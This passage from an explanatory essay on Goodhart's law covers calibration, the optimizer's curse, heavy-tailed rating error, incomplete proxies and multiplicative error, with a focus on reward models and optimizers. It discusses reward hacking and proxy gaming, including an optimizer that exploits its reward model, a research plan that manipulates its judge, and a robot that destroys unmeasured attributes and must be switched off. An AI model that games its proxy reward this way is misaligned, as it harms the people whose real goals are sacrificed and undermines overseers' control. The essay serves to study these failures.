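exp(−v²/2)·exp(−(4 − v)²/2),

which is proportional to exp(−(v − 2)²). The expected value of V is therefore 2. The noise has the same variance as the true value, so half of any unusual rating is luck. Carroll and Ruppert call this fraction the attenuation factor. In general it is the variance of V divided by the variance of the rating.

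Halving every rating produces a calibrated proxy and changes the error from classical to Berkson, although the raters and the answers are the same. Halving doesn't change the order of the answers, so a developer who keeps the top 1% keeps the same answers either way. Under a KL penalty, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. With raw ratings, the average rating rises by 2/β and V by 1/β, while with halved ratings both rise by 1/(2β). In this example, calibration makes each score equal the average V of the answers that receive it, but it doesn't improve the answers available.

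The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler studied this kind of overestimate in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because high estimates tend to contain lucky errors. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about their paper, quotes an example in which every option is truly worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty, and all of that is error. In the rating example, the highest-rated of thirty answers has an average rating of about 2.9 and an average V of about 1.4. The developer overestimates it by about 1.4, which is less than when every option is worthless, and still gains from choosing. In a 2007 correction to the figures in their paper, Smith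 and Winkler confirmed that the overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

Their remedy is to start with a prior distribution for the true values, update it on the estimates with Bayes' rule, and choose the option with the highest updated average. The paper's reason, in a passage quoted by a commenter, is that the raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the person choosing knows only the estimates, so the estimates need to be unbiased given what that person knows. Calibration is this second property, and unbiased error does not guarantee it.

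The *AISC team report*, written by a group at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, applies the argument to Goodhart's law. If an agent's beliefs are right and it picks the action with the highest expected true utility given its evidence, that action is worth, on average, what the agent expected. The result can still be bad in any one case, but the agent couldn't have chosen better with the same evidence.

### When the correction changes the choice

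Another commenter under the blog post said that the correction usually won't change which option ranks first, and that its main use is to help people prepare for disappointment. This is true if the noise has the same normal distribution for every option and V is normal too. There are two important exceptions.

A decision-maker may know that some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labeled 50, with no noise. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each label is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box labeled 60 looks best, but the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine, so the box labeled 50 held the most.

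It is possible to avoid the mistake without knowing that number. The nine labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of 72, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so almost all the variation between the labels is probably noise. If we treat the boxes' true contents as draws from one normal distribution, the best estimate for the box labelled 60 is only about 49, which is less than 50. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a correction of this type beat existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

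In the other exception, the noise is heavy-tailed and nobody can tell which ratings it has affected. Suppose the noise in the rating example has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of answers and 10 for the remaining 1%. Low ratings hardly change in meaning, because few of them come from the noisy group, but very high ratings come almost entirely from that group.

| Rating | Expected V with ordinary noise | Expected V if 1% of ratings are very noisy |
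|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

An answer rated 6 is worth less on average than an answer rated 1. A calibrated proxy ranks answers rated near 4.3 highest and marks down the more extreme ones. The *AISC team report* found the same pattern in simulations where each action's error was normal with its own randomly drawn spread. Average true utility was highest at moderate scores and fell toward the overall average at very high ones. In another simulation, the errors clustered around −1, 0 and 1, and average utility rose and fell several times as the score increased.

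In these cases, calibration prevents the collapse in Theorem 5, but true utility still doesn't grow without limit as it does in Theorem 6. In the example with very noisy ratings, the ratings carry too little information to raise the best expected V above about 1.9, unless a rating is above 190 or so.

### Where calibration fails

The guarantees so far require the reward model to output the correct average, which developers have to estimate from a limited number of ratings. The estimate is the ideal score plus an error that depends on which answers were in the training data and acts much like classical error. In the first rating example, the ideal score has variance 1/2. If estimation adds independent error with variance 1/4, a score of u is worth only two-thirds of u. If that error is heavy-tailed, the failure in Theorem 5 becomes possible again. Real measurements often contain both kinds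 of error. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health*, a simulation study, put the error in fine-particle measurements at 43% classical and 57% Berkson.

The estimates are least accurate at high scores, where optimization relies on them most. The bounded-variance example in the previous section goes wrong only in the top one in 12,000 outcomes by score, and a training set of 10,000 answers would contain, on average, fewer than one of these. A model that is too simple can fail even with unlimited data. For the noisy ratings in the table, the best straight-line correction multiplies every rating by about a third, so it gives a rating of 6 a score of 2, when such answers are worth 0.34.

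More data also doesn't help if raters share a bias. Least squares fits the average rating, so if most raters like confident answers whether or not they are correct, the model learns to reward confidence. Statisticians usually estimate measurement noise from the differences between repeated measurements of the same thing, as Carroll and Ruppert explain, but this misses an error that all the raters share because it cancels out when one rating is subtracted from another.

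Suppose that the true value, the shared bias and each rater's individual noise are independent and each have variance 1. Disagreement between raters reflects only the individual noise, so a developer would conclude that two-thirds of the variance in ratings is real quality, when only one-third is. An answer rated 6 would get a score of 4 but be worth 2. The potassium study could correct its questionnaire against urine samples, but there is no equivalent measurement for the quality of an essay.

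Developers of chatbots also usually ask for comparisons instead of numerical ratings. They show people two answers, A and B, and fit scores so that the probability of preferring A is

1/(1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B))).

These scores recover V, up to a choice of unit and an added constant, if raters see the true difference in value plus noise with a suitable distribution that is the same for every comparison. Otherwise, the gap in scores measures how much raters agree, not how much better one answer is. If 99% of raters prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, the gap is 4.6. If only 60% prefer a correct medical answer to a dangerously wrong one, because the error is hard to notice, the gap is 0.4. A reward model can therefore predict preferences perfectly and still give more than ten times as much reward for fixing the typo as for correcting the medical answer.

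Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, objects more generally to relying on Bayesian corrections. These corrections give calibrated results if the prior is correct, or sometimes if it at least includes the truth. But the world is more complicated than any model an agent can hold, so the prior will probably leave the truth out, and the corrected score is then another imperfect proxy. The *AISC team report* makes the same point and calls it a second-level Goodhart's law, but expresses hope that the gap left to exploit is smaller. Demski accepts that learning from many past estimates can mostly deal with lucky errors. It can't deal with what he calls extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between proxy and value changes at extreme scores that the learner has rarely or never encountered.

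Calibration is also specific to the set of outcomes on which someone established it. Classical error can be a property of the measuring instrument alone, but the average true value at a given score also depends on the pool of outcomes. If the same raters, with the same noise, score answers whose true values have a variance of 1/4 instead of 1, an answer rated 4 is worth 0.8 on average instead of 2. A reward model that is calibrated on one model's answers can therefore overrate another's.

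The KL-penalized optimum avoids this problem in theory, because it only reweights the base policy's answers. The guarantee depends on calibration at the scores that get the most weight. In the first rating example, with halved ratings and β = 0.1, the average score under the optimal policy is 5. The base policy produces a score that high about once in a trillion answers, so no rater has seen one.

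## The case that independent error is the wrong description

Both views so far describe a proxy as true utility plus an error, and disagree about how the error behaves. Other critics reject this description because they think proxies usually fail for reasons that have little to do with random error. A measure that works in familiar situations may stop working in unfamiliar ones, or an optimizer may raise the measured quantity by sacrificing something nobody measured.

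### Proxies that stop working in new domains

The review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that warned of manipulative research plans also calls independence implausible. People adopt a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary circumstances, but elsewhere it may be unrelated to what they want or even move the opposite way. Smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but they wouldn't be in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. The review puts the research plan that manipulates its judge in the same category, and describes such effects as unlikely to behave like independent noise.

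Suppose that happiness V has a standard normal distribution and that counting smiles measures it exactly, except in one outcome in a million. In that outcome the world is full of smiling dummies, the score is 10, and V is −2. Outcomes that score above 4 have an average V of 4.0. Outcomes that score above 5 have an average V of −0.4, because 78% of them are dummy worlds. Nearly all outcomes that score above 6 are dummy worlds, and their average V is −2.0.

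We could call this an error, with X equal to 0 in ordinary worlds and 12 in dummy worlds. But a sample of 10,000 outcomes has a 99% chance of containing no dummy worlds, in which case the proxy would look perfect. The result of strong selection depends entirely on how good the dummy worlds are, and it matches Theorem 5 only if they are as good on average as ordinary worlds.

Small errors do little damage, however they depend on V. If the score is always within ε of V, and a is the outcome with the highest score, then for any other outcome b

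V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

A large loss therefore requires outcomes with badly wrong scores. According to the reviewer, these outcomes lie in domains that the proxy's designers never considered.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways optimizing a metric can fail. The 2023 post deals with the "regressional" kind, where high scores contain lucky errors. The smiling dummies are closer to the extremal kind, which Demski thought Bayesian methods couldn't handle.

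Such a shift can happen without extreme scores. A commenter under the post imagined people judging research partly by who produced it, which a machine can't change. If they take two points off machine-written papers, a machine paper rated 5 needs features that would normally earn a 7. It will therefore differ from the human papers rated 5, and the usual relationship between rating and quality may not hold for it.

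The review also criticizes the post for never discussing what the initial distribution, from which optimization selects, means. The post suggests one example, a random document of 10,000 bits, but nearly all such documents are gibberish. Suppose that judges always recognize gibberish as worthless, and that their errors are independent of value among readable documents. Error and value are then dependent across the whole distribution, because both occur only in readable documents. Whether they are independent therefore depends on the initial distribution as well as the judges, so a defense of independence must specify that distribution.

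### Where independent error could come from

The post advises anyone who relies on an evaluator to have light-tailed errors, a reason to think training differs from selection, or a story about why dependence works in their favor. A commenter agreed that the advice was literally correct but called it "almost a null advice". The commenter thought independence was a bad assumption, and light tails are not enough without it. So in practice everyone needs one of the other two options, and the theorems don't help with either.

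The commenter then looked for a setting that would justify the assumption. For small changes to a complex system, almost any relationship is approximately linear, so errors add to the true value. A linear system is also easy to analyze, so a diligent analyst could account for everything predictable and leave only error unrelated to the true value. But this justification holds only near the system's starting point, and the theorems are about strong optimization, which moves the system far from there.

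Thomas and Kwa replied that additivity is only a definition, and that they expected they could relax independence. The commenter answered that any weaker condition would also need a realistic setting.

Their main defense was the toy model of a plan's features described earlier. They also compared X to a residual in statistics, since U is an estimator's best guess at V. But a best guess is a calibrated proxy, whose error depends on V.

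The defense based on features has a gap too. Let A stand for the features that raise both rating and quality, and C for those that raise only the rating. A third group, B, contains whatever makes a plan good without affecting its rating. Then

V = A + B, U = A + C, and X = C − B.

Even if A, B and C are independent of one another, the covariance of X and V is −Var(B), so the error X can be independent of V only if the proxy omits nothing that varies between plans.

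In this case the omission is harmless, though. Selecting on U changes the distributions of A and C but not that of B, so

E[V | U ≥ t] = E[A | A + C ≥ t] + E[B].

Theorems 5 and 6 still apply, with A in place of V. An omitted feature causes harm only if it tends to decrease as the measured features increase.

The same commenter suggested another alternative to independence, an elliptical distribution, whose contours are ellipses like those of a normal distribution but whose tails can be heavier. For such distributions, the average V at a score of u is a fixed fraction of u, however heavy the tails are. Suppose that X and V are uncorrelated and heavy-tailed, with X spread twice as widely as V. If they are independent, with tails like exp(−√|x|), strong selection does not raise the average V, but if their joint distribution is elliptical, the average V is always a fifth of the score and grows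 without limit as the score rises.

The reply was that an elliptical distribution could arise if every feature of a plan affected both error and value to some degree, but that independence might be more natural, because the tricks that produce enormous errors probably have little to do with quality. Neither side offered evidence for this judgment about how persuasive tricks work.

### Failure without noise

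*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* lists *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, as related work. Under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Other work covers when this actually happens.

*Constructing Goodhart*, an earlier blog post, argues that noise does not explain how optimizing a proxy causes harm. If a proxy is the true goal plus unrelated noise of constant size, maximizing it is still the best policy. Theorem 5 shows that this can fail when the noise is heavy-tailed, but independent noise still never does harm. The post's example of actual harm is the old story of Soviet nail factories that were given targets for the number of nails and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

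The value of a factory's output depends on the number, size and strength of its nails. The number of nails is a good proxy for value when deciding how many machines to install, because extra machines don't change the nails' size or strength, but a bad one when choosing the mold, because a smaller mold produces more nails by making each one smaller.

Even so, a factory with a randomly chosen mold probably wouldn't see any harm at first from pushing for more nails. If the mold is far too big, shrinking it produces more nails and brings them closer to the right size. But managers quickly make any change that improves one thing without making another worse, so most factories end up at a Pareto optimum, where making more nails must make something else worse. This may still help for a while if the factory has been making too few nails, but eventually it does harm.

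### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this idea into a theorem. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a minimum value, and true utility increases with each attribute. A cost function, which also increases with each attribute, determines which states are feasible. The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world continuously, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model has no randomness, and the proxy measures the attributes it includes perfectly.

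Their Theorem 1 is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the process would not have converged.

One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point, and the same happens when any other pair of attributes is used as the proxy. If no attribute can go below zero, the best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a true utility of 20. Maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1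 each to revenue and engagement and nothing to the others, for a true utility of 14.1.

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a smaller example. True utility is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty, and the proxy is x alone. Neither can be negative, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Maximizing x instead gives y = 0 and x = log₂ 19, for a total of about 4.25.

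Starting from (3, 3), true utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25. This is one route an optimizer could take from (3, 3):

| Stage | Proxy x | Omitted feature y | True utility x + y | Proxy error −y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | −3.00 |
| Budget used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | −3.00 |
| Trading y for x | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | −2.00 |
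| Trading y for x | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | −1.00 |
| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |

In models with noise, selection goes wrong by favoring outcomes whose utility the proxy overestimates. Here the proxy never overestimates utility, and its error shrinks to zero as the optimizer does more damage. Once the budget has run out, the error also determines true utility exactly, so the two are far from independent. For example, an error of −2 means that y is 2, so x is 4 and true utility is 6.

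The example can also be compared directly with threshold selection. Draw an affordable state at random, with every point equally likely. Its average true utility is about 3.8. Among states with a given x, the average is

x + ½·log₂(20 − 2ˣ),

because y is equally likely to be anything between 0 and what the budget allows. This average rises to about 5.1 at x = 3.74 and then falls to 4.25 at the highest possible score. It is the same rise and fall that heavy-tailed noise can produce, but nothing in this pool is noisy or heavy-tailed.

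Even picking the highest score yields 4.25, more than the 3.8 from a random draw. So whether optimization does harm depends on the baseline. The threshold theorems compare the result with the average of the pool, while Neth and *Constructing Goodhart* compare it with a status quo that people have already improved.

### When omission does harm

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad, since the omitted attributes might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every utility level, the set of states that are at least that good and meet the resource constraint is closed and bounded, ignoring the attributes' minimum values. Roughly, going far enough in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or makes the world worse than the chosen level. This tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute brings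 less benefit or uses more resources.

They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy the robot could have and every utility level, optimization ends at or below that level if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0, the optimizer would take it there, because doing so raises the proxy x from 4.25 to 4.32. True utility would fall from 4.25 to about −5.7.

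Neth objects that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the guarantee depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. The example satisfies Compactness, but an optimizer starting from (2, 2) improves the outcome because y can't go below zero. The theorem shows only that optimization would do harm if the minimum were low enough.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. If utility has a lower bound, every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of feasible states is unbounded below once we ignore the minimum values, so it isn't compact. But proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks all states as before, so the optimizer does the same damage in the same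 cases, but Compactness no longer holds. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

Neth replaces Compactness with two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state that maximizes true utility, some omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today.

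Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy can't produce the best possible state, because it drives every omitted feature to its minimum (Theorem 1). Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves utility lower than at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the optimizer starts, since the best state has y = 3.32, above its minimum of 0. No state with y = 0 has utility above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

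Neth also defines two measures of the damage. The ideal loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state that maximizes the proxy, which is 2.4 here. The actual loss is the true utility of the status quo minus that of the state that maximizes the proxy, which is 1.75 if the status quo is (3, 3) and −0.25 if it is (2, 2). Finding and maximizing the true utility function is worthwhile if the utility lost in doing so is less than the ideal loss.

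The new conditions also require less of the utility function. Compactness may stop holding if we change the utility values, even if the ranking of states stays the same. Actual Balance depends only on that ranking, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The harm follows from it and Theorem 1 in one step, so nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether the condition is true. But the condition does turn a vague worry into a question that people can often answer. Would we be worse off than today if the thing we don't measure fell as low as it can go, however much we had of what we do measure? For a university department that counts publications and ignores their significance, one of Neth's own examples, the answer is plausibly yes. For a reward model that ignores punctuation, it may well be no.

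The results also concern only the end of the process. Neth points out that they don't establish how long the decline takes, because that would require assumptions about the optimizer's path. True utility might fall immediately or only after a long period of improvement.

### Whether improvement always has a price

Another commenter under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found Theorem 1 unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because it assumes that increasing any attribute always requires giving something up. The commenter objected that this leaves no room for efficiency gains or for deals that benefit everyone. The commenter's example is someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason and is tired and miserable all day. Moving to the bed would improve everything this person cares about without giving anything up.

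A second commenter replied that every improvement uses some resources in practice, since even a computation takes energy, and that using a small amount still leaves room for mutually beneficial trades. The first commenter answered that the model might allow this interpretation, but most readers wouldn't have it in mind.

The objection is partly right. The model allows improvements without sacrifice while some of the budget is unspent, as in the first step from (3, 3) in the table, but it rules out changes that improve one attribute, worsen none and use no more of the budget. A better machine design is such a change, and so is a negotiation that prevents a war. An optimizer might discover such changes while pursuing x, and this would in effect enlarge its budget.

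In Neth's example, the budget would have to grow from 20 to 65 before the state with y = 0 was worth 6, as much as the starting point (3, 3). The best state at that budget would be worth about 10. Efficiency gains can therefore compensate for the loss, but they have to be large, and the optimizer still drives y to zero.

The objection is stronger for a weak optimizer in a badly organized world, where most available improvements involve no sacrifice. As in the nail factory, trade-offs become the norm only after the easy improvements run out.

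### Remedies when the proxy is incomplete

Remedies for noise, such as collecting more ratings or making errors lighter-tailed, don't help here. In Neth's example the proxy already measures x perfectly, and no amount of data about x reveals what is happening to y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, provided the proxy scores the included attributes as true utility would with the others held fixed. They admit that this is hard to do when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown.

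The second is to update the proxy regularly. An attribute's sensitivity is defined as the extra utility from a small increase divided by its extra cost. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, increasing x costs four times as much as increasing y by the same amount, so y has four times the sensitivity. The designer should therefore tell the robot to maximize y for a while.

This doesn't work against a robot that may waste resources. In the worst case, such a robot destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the designer's best option is to switch it off at once. If the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only as far as the proxy requires, then a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement as long as the robot stays close to its starting point. The designer can repeat this, provided the robot doesn't change the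 world faster than people can react. When the two remedies are combined, so that the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds everything else fixed, the process converges to the best possible state.

Neth replies that this requires the designer to measure, at some point, every attribute and its effect on true utility. Anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding strategy is to optimize the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires only that people can tell whether true utility is rising or falling, though it doesn't guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement.

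Even this may be difficult. The damage may appear only after a delay or in something nobody measures, and things may get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. For an AI system, the strategy also requires that people can still switch the system off when they notice the damage.

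## What happens when error grows with the value being measured

In the models of omission, proxies fail even without random error. Most real proxies have some random error, and it may be larger for ambitious plans, which Thomas and Kwa expect to have bigger effects and be harder to evaluate.

When larger plans have larger errors, strong selection on the proxy often works better than Theorem 5 suggests, even though the largest plans get the least reliable scores. A very high score is then evidence of a large plan as well as a large error. Whether that helps depends on whether large plans tend to turn out well.

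### Error that multiplies the value

Suppose an evaluator's mistakes are proportional to the value being measured, so that U = V·M, where V is positive and M is a positive random factor independent of V. The error is then X = V(M − 1), which grows with V. If M = 2, the evaluator overrates a plan worth 10 by 10 and a plan worth 1,000 by 1,000.

Let M have a power-law tail, so that Pr(M ≥ m) is about c/m^α for large m. An outcome worth v passes a threshold t if M is at least t/v, and the probability of this is about

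c·(v/t)^α = v^α · (c/t^α).

The threshold appears only in the second factor, which is the same for every outcome. At any high threshold, an outcome worth twice as much is therefore 2^α times as likely to pass. Among the survivors, the density of V at v is proportional to its original density times v^α, which gives

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V^(1+α)] / E[V^α].

Averaging the probability of passing the threshold t over all values of v also gives Pr(U ≥ t) ≈ E[V^α]·Pr(M ≥ t). This is Breiman's lemma, which Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth (2018), in *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions*, trace to a 1965 paper by Leo Breiman. It requires V to have a lighter tail than M, a condition that *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states as E[V^(α+ε)] being finite for some ε > 0. The limit for the average of V requires E[V^(1+α+ε)] to be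 finite.

If V is lognormal and ln V has variance σ², the limit is exp(ασ²) times the original average, or 7.4 times for α = 2 and σ = 1. For example, let ln V have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Pr(M ≥ m) = 1/m² for m ≥ 1. The average V is 1.65 before selection, 6.7 among outcomes that score above 10 (the top 5.6%), and 11.9 among those that score above 100 (the top 0.07%). It never exceeds 12.2. If M were instead an independent additive error, with U = V + M, the average V among outcomes that score above 1,000 would be 1.66, almost the same as before selection.

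The gain is smaller when the error's tail is heavier. With σ = 1, the gain is a factor of 20 for α = 3 and 2.7 for α = 1. If V has a heavier power-law tail than M, the extreme values come mainly from V instead of M, and the average V grows in proportion to the threshold.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative error into independent additive error, since ln U = ln V + ln M. If M has a power-law tail, ln M has an exponential tail, which is the borderline case between Theorems 5 and 6. The finite gain here has the same cause as the plateau at 0.81 that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found for exponential error.

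If V and M are both lognormal, the average V keeps growing as the score rises. When ln V has variance σ² and ln M has variance τ², the average V at a score of u is proportional to u raised to the power σ²/(σ² + τ²), which is always below 1. With σ² = 1, τ² = 4 and both logarithms averaging zero, the average V is 5.9 at a score of 1,000 and 23.6 at a score of a million. If an error with the same distribution as M were added to V instead of multiplying it, the average V would eventually return to its average across all scores as the score rose.

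At the other extreme, some distributions have tails heavier than any power law, such as Pr(M ≥ m) = 1/(1 + ln m). The ratio of Pr(M ≥ t/v) to Pr(M ≥ t) then approaches 1 as t rises, so good outcomes lose their advantage and the gain disappears.

Research on outliers has a similar contrast. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, study what someone should believe after seeing one extreme observation. Earlier work had shown that if the unknown quantity is a location, to which heavy-tailed noise is added, the person ends up ignoring the observation. Andrade and O'Hagan prove that if the unknown is a scale θ, which multiplies the noise, the observation reweights the person's beliefs by a factor θ^α, which favors larger values. They call this "partial rejection" of the outlier. The additive result corresponds to Theorem 5 and the multiplicative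 one to the finite gain. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) uses tails heavier than any power law to get complete rejection for scales too.

The gain doesn't carry over to the policies behind Corollary 1, which get huge rewards with almost no KL divergence. In the lognormal example with α = 2, a policy can raise its average reward by 150 if it moves 75 millionths of its probability to answers that score above a million. Those answers are 7.4 times as good as usual, but the policy gives them so rarely that the average V rises by less than 0.001.

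Multiplicative error also includes an optimistic assumption. A positive factor can't give a bad outcome a good score, so the evaluator may get the size of an effect badly wrong but never its direction. Suppose that V is equally likely to be 1 or −5, that the factor has a 1/m² tail, and that the evaluator sometimes gets the sign wrong. Bad outcomes are five times as large, so a bad outcome with the wrong sign is 25 times as likely to score above a high threshold as a good outcome with the right sign. If the evaluator gets 1% of signs wrong, the outcomes with very high scores have an average V of −0.2. At 4%, the average is −2.1, slightly worse than the −2 of a random pick.

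### Plans that differ in scale

A model closer to what Thomas and Kwa describe lets V be negative and gives each plan a scale S, which multiplies both its value and its error:

V = S·Z₁, X = S·Z₂.

Suppose the true value is V = SZ₁ and the error is X = SZ₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances a and b, and S is a positive scale independent of both. A research memo might have a scale of 1, and a plan to reorganize the economy a scale of 1,000. V and X are uncorrelated but far from independent, because a large error makes a large scale more likely, and therefore a value far from zero in either direction.

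Among plans of any one scale, V and X are independent and normal, so the average V at a score of u is u·a/(a + b). The scale cancels because it multiplies both spreads equally. The answer is therefore the same for every scale, and

E[V | U = u] = u·a/(a + b),

whatever the distribution of S. However heavy its tail is, the average V grows without limit as the score rises.

The commenter under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* preferred this elliptical distribution to independence. One author pictured each plan as a point with coordinates V and X, whose direction from the origin is roughly uniform and whose distance from it is heavy-tailed. A plan with a high score is then probably far from the origin, in a direction that increases both V and X.

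*Tail Conditional Expectations for Elliptical Distributions* (Landsman and Valdez, 2003) proves the general result for insurers, who want to know the expected contribution of each line of business to an unusually large total loss. For any elliptical distribution with a finite average, each line's share of the excess is proportional to its covariance with the total. Here, V and X correspond to the lines of business and U to the total. A heavier tail changes how far U exceeds the threshold, but not the proportions of the excess that come from V and X.

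Suppose V follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with tails like 1/x³, and X has the same distribution but is twice as spread out. If V and X share a scale, V makes up a fifth of a high score on average. If they keep the same individual distributions but are independent, a high score nearly always comes from a large V alone or a large X alone, and X is 2³ = 8 times as likely to be the large one. V then makes up a ninth of the score on average, and eight in nine high-scoring plans have an ordinary V.

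The advantage of a shared scale is modest here because both power laws have the same exponent, so Theorem 5 doesn't apply. With tails like exp(−√|x|), as in the earlier comparison, the entire gain comes from the shared scale. With power laws heavier than 1/x², independence does better if X is more spread out than V.

The shared scale and independent error also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. In the Student t example with a shared scale, plans that score 100 have an average V of 20, but about 19% have a negative V and about 6% have a V below −20. With independent error, few plans with that score are disastrous, because most are ordinary plans with a large positive error. Someone who cares about the average would prefer the shared scale, but someone who needs to avoid disasters might not.

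Selection on U can keep improving V even when the two are more loosely connected. Das and Fasen (2016), in *Risk contagion under regular variation and asymptotic tail independence*, study the expected loss of one part of a financial system when another part, or the whole market, suffers an extreme loss. The two losses can be so loosely connected that extreme values of one almost never coincide with equally rare values of the other, yet the expected loss still goes to infinity under very general conditions. The same would hold for V under selection on U if the two had this relationship, heavy tails and no negative values.

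### How much to believe a trial

Eric Neyman's 2023 post *How much do you believe your results?* applies similar reasoning to health research. In its example, two thousand trials each measure one intervention, and the interventions' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half.

Someone who knows which trials are noisy should multiply a result by 0.5 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Someone who sees only the results has to guess the group from them. High results come mostly from noisy trials, so as the result increases, expected quality rises, falls and then rises again. If the noise level follows a lognormal distribution instead, expected quality peaks at 0.57 for a result of 2.8 and keeps falling as results increase further. In that case, no result makes an intervention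 likely to be in the top quarter.

Neyman then asks what would happen if the interventions whose quality is most uncertain were also the hardest to measure, and leaves the question open. The shared-scale model is one way to answer it. If quality in the second group also has a standard deviation of 3, the right multiplier is 0.5 in both groups, so there is no need to know which trials are noisy.

| Trial result | Expected quality if only the noise is larger in the second group | Expected quality if the spread of quality is larger too |
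|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The noise is the same in both columns, but a result of 10 is five times as impressive in the last column because the noisy trials there test interventions that could plausibly be that good.

Stronger selection can keep raising average value even if the spread of value grows more slowly than the spread of error. Suppose that S has a power-law tail, the spread of X is proportional to S, and the spread of V is proportional to S^γ, where γ is less than 1. Among plans with a given scale and score, the average V is the score times V's share of the variance. Very high scores come from plans whose errors are about as large as the score u, so V's share is about u^(2γ)/u² and the average V is proportional to u^(2γ−1). As u increases, this average grows if γ is above 1/2 and shrinks to zero if γ is below it. So if some plans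 have errors 100 times as large as others, their values need to vary more than 10 times as much for stronger selection to keep raising the average V.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published a model in 2011 in which the error grows with the estimate but the spread of true value stays fixed. The true effect of a donation is normal with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and a rough estimate of u has an error with a standard deviation of u. The best guess at the true effect is then u/(1 + u²), which peaks at 0.5 when u = 1 and falls as u grows further. The peak is higher when several independent estimates agree on u. With four, it is 1, at u = 2.

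Toby Ord doubted in the comments that error grows this fast and suggested that it grows as u/2 or the square root of u. With u/2, the best guess rises to a maximum of 1 and then falls. With the square root, the best guess is u/(1 + u), which keeps rising toward 1.

Carl Shulman objected to the fixed spread of true value. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an effect seven standard deviations above average is one in hundreds of billions, yet vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Someone who believed that true value was distributed this way would dismiss any evidence for such an intervention as an error or a hoax. GiveWell replied that it had used the normal distribution to keep the illustration simple and that a lognormal one would be defensible. Shulman thought that a lognormal distribution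 had the same problem to a lesser degree.

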